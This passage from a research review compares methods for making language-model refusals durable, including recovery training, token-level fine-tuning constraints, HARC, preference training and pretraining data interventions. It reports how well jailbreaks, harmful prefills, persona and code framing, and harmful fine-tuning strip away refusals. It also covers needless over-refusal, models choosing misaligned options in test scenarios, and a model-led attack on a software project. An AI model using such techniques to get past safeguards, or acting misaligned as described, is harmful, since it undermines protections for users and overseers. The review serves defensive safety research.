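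Recovery therefore extends well past the 100 tokens used in the original training, though it weakens with distance. Recovery training didn't make this Gemma model refuse more harmless requests that contain alarming words (12.8%, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model), but the researchers report that it did so in Llama 2. It also didn't protect Gemma against one kind of automatically rewritten prompt, which succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the ordinary one. Safety training that covers later tokens doesn't necessarily help when a misleading prompt has led the model to answer.

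The gain in depth was also fragile. When the researchers fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca using LoRA, its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10% within 50 steps.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the durability that Qi and colleagues found, because the two tests measured different things. Qi and colleagues tested direct requests after fine-tuning, while the later test supplied a harmful opening. A model can keep refusing direct requests after it has lost the ability to recover from such an opening. The models and datasets also differed. Still, if harmless fine-tuning can destroy the ability to recover this fast, that ability can't fully explain why direct refusals survived. Testing one model with and without harmful openings at several points during fine-tuning would show which ability it loses first.

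Harm recognition lasted longer than either. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses a probe to read activations at an inserted marker. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still detected more than 99% of harmful replies at 100 tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it detected about 90% in Gemma. Recovery training had added a new behaviour on top of this recognition, and fine-tuning removed that behaviour first, as the broken-routing account predicts.

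### Protecting the opening instead

A different way to use the finding about token depth is to accept that refusal depends on the opening and stop later fine-tuning from changing it. Qi and colleagues did this with the limits on the first five tokens described earlier. Their objective multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by a weight

*w* = 2σ( β log( p_chat / p_new ) )

Here p_chat and p_new are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give the token, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. When fine-tuning starts, the two probabilities are equal, so *w* is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the new model makes a token more likely than the original did, *w* shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster.

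Suppose fine-tuning has made a token 7.4 times as likely, so that the logarithm is −2. If it is one of the second to fifth tokens, where β = 2, *w* is about 0.04 and further training on it nearly stops. If it comes later, where β = 0.1, *w* is 0.90. The formula also shows why the method needed a gradual start. The limits have no effect on the first step, so a large first step can damage refusals.

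The protection also worked against harmful datasets other than the 100 harmful answers. After training on examples of total obedience, the attack success rate was 8.1%, compared with 79.5% without the protection. With the trigger phrase, it was 10.9%, compared with 90.9%. Results for Gemma were similar. The protected models learned to write summaries and database queries almost as well as under ordinary fine-tuning, but Llama's accuracy on school mathematics reached only 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under ordinary fine-tuning.

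Adding recovery training to this protection made no consistent difference. With both, the rates were 5.2% for harmful answers (4.6% with protection alone), 3.0% for total obedience (8.1%) and 12.7% for the trigger phrase (10.9%). If greater token depth were the main thing preserving refusals through fine-tuning, the combination should have done better. Protecting the original opening was apparently enough to get most of the benefit on direct requests.

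This result supports the surface-change account, but the method changes the later fine-tuning and doesn't make the safety training itself more durable. It therefore works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it. A company that sells fine-tuning through its own service could require it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

### Other ways to train the rest of the reply

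Bach and colleagues changed later tokens without writing recovery examples. They first built a teacher by exaggerating the difference between the chat model and its base model. For each token, the teacher's logit is

1.2 × (chat logit) − 0.2 × (base logit)

If the chat model gives a token a logit of 4 and the base model gives it 2, the teacher gives it 4.4. If the chat model gives it 2 and the base model gives it 4, the teacher gives it 1.6. The researchers trained the chat model to imitate this teacher. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they also penalised large logits for the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most relative to the chat model.

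They then tested the models with harmful openings. In a separate test, they fine-tuned each model on Dolly with LoRA and made direct requests. The table shows the rates of harmful replies without and with the extra training.

| Model | After a harmful opening | On direct requests after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
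| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

Both kinds of robustness improved in every model, and models that improved more on one tended to improve more on the other. Harmful replies after harmful openings fell by 98% in Llama 2 and by 48% in Qwen 2.5, and these two models also had the largest and smallest relative improvements after fine-tuning (79% and 44%). Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but this pattern is what one would expect if token depth contributes to durability.

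The comparison with recovery examples supports the same conclusion. On Llama 2, Bach and colleagues found that the two methods gave equal results after harmless fine-tuning (4.4% each) and nearly equal results after harmful openings (0.5% and 0.8%). The methods have little in common except that both train later positions in harmful contexts. However, neither comparison included a model given the same amount of extra safety training only on the opening. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that such training might not have helped, since 256 ordinary safety examples did not protect their Llama model from 100 harmless ones. But they used a different model and a different kind of fine-tuning.

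After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama 3.1 gave harmful replies to 25.5% of direct requests. Using the same method as a repair lowered this to 1.0%. Testing only direct requests would have missed a remaining weakness. When the researchers supplied harmful openings, the repaired model still gave harmful replies 44.5% of the time, close to the original chat model's 47.4%.

After the extra training, 196 of Qwen 3's 384 replies that started with a harmful opening were safe and also included explicit reasoning about safety, up from 9. Some of the recovery therefore involved reconsidering the request in writing. The tests of general ability would not have shown whether the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

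Lyu and colleagues tried to train the model to refuse even after harmful text anywhere in its reply. For each training example, they tried inserting 50 harmful tokens at each of 32 random positions in a refusal. They kept the position where the model most favoured continuing the harmful answer over refusing, and trained the model to refuse from there. The table compares attack success rates for this and the two other kinds of training on the Llama 2 chat model, with harmful text of two lengths.

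| Training | 25 tokens, middle of a refusal | 100 tokens, middle of a refusal | 25 tokens, start of reply | 100 tokens, start of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on harmful text in the middle of a reply largely carried over to harmful openings, but it did not always work better than training on openings. For Gemma 2 9B, a 25-token harmful opening succeeded 13.8% of the time after mid-reply training and 7.1% after training on openings. Both methods did worse with 100 harmful tokens at the start than with 25. This resembles the narrow-coverage account, applied to positions in a reply instead of languages or subjects, because a model recovers best from the kinds of interruption it was trained on.

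The new training also lowered the success rate of prompts containing automatically optimised text from 34.5% to 2.5%. All of these attacks change the text a model processes without changing its weights, so the results don't measure how well the training survives fine-tuning.

### Strengthening the link between harm and refusal

The broken-routing account instead suggests strengthening the connection between harm recognition and refusal. *HARC* tries to do this in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

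The researchers first measured the harm and refusal signals during three kinds of successful attack. Assigning the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Rewording the request weakened the harm signal. Presenting the request as computer code weakened both. In the first two cases, the harm signal was strong again once the model was writing its harmful reply. The researchers therefore trained the signals both in the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply.

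Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the harm and refusal directions. For a harmful request, training lowers

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, this loss is 0.4, entirely because the refusal signal is weak. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down. Training also includes written refusals, and a KL penalty keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

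The loss raises both signals on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones. The method's full name describes this as coupling, but no term in the loss makes one signal depend on the other. After training, the two directions were more similar in the layers concerned, so the signals may have become connected, but the model might also have learned to produce each one separately.

The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, so we can see what each contributed. In the table, harmfulness is a judge's average score from 0 to 1 over three kinds of altered prompt. The refusal figures are for harmless requests that look harmful.

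| Training | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: needless refusals | Qwen: harmfulness | Qwen: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 10.9% | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| Written refusals | 0.18 | 23.9% | 0.31 | 33.9% |
| Written refusals and KL penalty | 0.23 | 6.5% | 0.40 | 9.6% |
| Full method | 0.12 | 3.5% | 0.17 | 2.6% |

Training on written refusals alone made both models safer but also much too cautious. Adding the KL penalty removed most of the excess caution but made the models somewhat less safe. Training the internal signals then roughly halved the remaining harmfulness and further reduced needless refusals. This is fairly good evidence that strengthening internal signals can make a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more inclined to refuse.

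Requests presented as code remained the hardest to stop, with a harmfulness score of 0.29 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. The researchers expected this because the method strengthens existing recognition, and these prompts produced little of it. The method also worked on much larger models. Across four kinds of altered prompt, harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.06 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.52 to 0.15 for Qwen 2.5 72B. However, the larger Qwen model also refused more requests needlessly on a second test, up from 2.7% to 14.8%.

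The improvement did not last under harmful fine-tuning. About 160 harmful examples returned the smaller Llama model to its original level of harmfulness, and it took roughly as many to undo training on written refusals. Circuit Breakers, a method that changes a model's activations on harmful requests more broadly, withstood up to about 400 examples. A third method, RepBend, showed no loss of safety, but only because the model refused nearly everything. It had rejected 88% of the harmless requests even before the attack.

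*HARC* argues that the method has few side effects and is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the activation space, which leaves an attacker little to change back. This explanation fits the results, although Circuit Breakers differs from the method in other ways too. Strengthening the connection between recognition and refusal evidently does not always make it more durable. The test used harmful examples, so it does not show whether the method would slow the loss of refusals under harmless fine-tuning, which is the failure that the routing account was meant to explain.

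### Reasoning and preferences

Methods such as HARC start from a model that already refuses. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked instead whether the choice of training method affects how refusal develops inside a base model. They trained the base versions of three models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on plain answers and refusals; supervised fine-tuning in which each answer followed written reasoning about whether the request was safe; and ORPO, a form of preference training similar to DPO.

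They tested the models on 2,000 harmful requests altered to get past refusal, and on 250 harmless requests that look harmful. The balanced score in the last column is calculated from their figures. As before, it averages the share of harmful requests that got no harmful reply and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Needless refusals | Balanced score |
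|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 6.0% | 69.3% |
| | Plain | 47.8% | 59.6% | 46.3% |
| | Reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 56.0% |
| | Preference | 21.8% | 34.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 0.4% | 70.3% |
| | Plain | 44.2% | 36.0% | 59.9% |
| | Reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | 80.3% |
| | Preference | 3.4% | 31.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | None | 51.2% | 17.2% | 65.8% |
| | Plain | 35.3% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
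| | Reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | 69.7% |
| | Preference | 18.8% | 32.0% | 74.6% |

Preference training held up best against altered prompts in all three models. Plain training made the models somewhat safer, but they refused so many harmless requests that their balanced scores all fell below those of the untrained base models. The base models' scores are too high, because some of their replies were probably too poor to count as harmful, and the check for needless refusals searched for standard phrases that base models rarely use. For Gemma, reasoning-based training nearly matched preference training on the balanced score, and the model refused almost no harmless requests.

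In Llama and Qwen, reasoning-based training made the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests grow gradually through the layers, whereas under plain and preference training the difference peaked in the middle or later layers and then declined. By this measure, reasoning-based training spread refusal over more of the network. However, these models did not resist altered prompts best, which suggests that spreading refusal out isn't what makes it robust.

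However, a signal can be present in many layers while only a few of them affect the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues also used activation patching to measure the effect of individual components. By this measure, refusal was highly concentrated in the Llama model trained on reasoning. Patching a single block in one late layer had an effect of 0.90, where 1 means a complete change in the model's preference between refusing and complying. Refusal was more diffuse in the preference-trained Llama and Gemma models. Whether a model counts as having "distributed" refusal can therefore depend on whether researchers measure the strength of a signal or its effects.

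The researchers describe their comparison as matched, but the training data also differed between methods. Plain and reasoning-based training used 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 safety prompts, while preference training used 11,179 preference pairs from a safety dataset and no Alpaca instructions. The larger share of safety data could explain some of the resistance to altered prompts, and it could also have reduced general ability. On a small multiple-choice test of knowledge, the preference-trained Llama model was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% after plain training and about 25% for guessing. A model that answers badly is less likely to give a harmful answer that a judge would count.

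Repeating preference training with the Alpaca instructions included would help separate the effect of the method from that of the data. The experiments tested altered prompts and direct changes to activations, but they did not measure how later fine-tuning affects the refusals, so they can't show whether spreading refusal across layers, by either measure, makes it more durable.

### Starting in pretraining

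All of the methods above add safety after pretraining. If Ji and colleagues are right that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, making that behaviour safer should help more, because models would then tend to return to safe behaviour.

Tice and colleagues tested part of this idea in their experiments on alignment pretraining, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. A model whose pretraining data included extra text about AI systems behaving well chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model without that text. Post-training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

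This is evidence that a tendency learned early can survive a good deal of later training. But post-training is a mild test of durability, because developers design it to improve behaviour and it usually encourages the same behaviour as the added text. Surviving it doesn't show that the tendency would withstand fine-tuning on harmful answers. The scenarios also measured how a model chooses to act as an AI rather than whether it refuses harmful requests, so a model could behave well in them and still answer a user's dangerous questions.

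In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues address harmful requests more directly. They add safety reflections, which are passages that discuss whether a text is safe, to the pretraining data so that a model learns to assess harmful content as well as predict it. As mentioned earlier, the models they compared performed differently only on tests harder than direct requests.

Sam and colleagues' experiment with different starting points came closest to testing training-stage depth itself. Earlier starts generally preserved more safety, but the earliest start did not always do best, so depth in this sense can't be all that matters. Their results can't be compared directly with HARC's, because fine-tuning on harmless mathematics is a much gentler test than the harmful examples that undid HARC.

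Filtering the pretraining data removes a capability instead of teaching a model not to use it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, far more than models protected only by post-training could. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities in unrelated areas.

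The difference in scale makes sense because changing a model's behaviour takes less information than teaching it a subject. A hundred examples may be enough to stop a model from refusing to reveal what it knows, but teaching it a subject it never learned takes far more text. The durability of filtering therefore doesn't show that refusals would last longer if models learned them earlier.

Filtering also has limits that refusal doesn't share. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a search tool retrieved it. Filtering also works only where developers can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Mythos 5's attack on a software project relied on skill in programming and persuasion, which developers could hardly remove from a model meant to write code and work with people.
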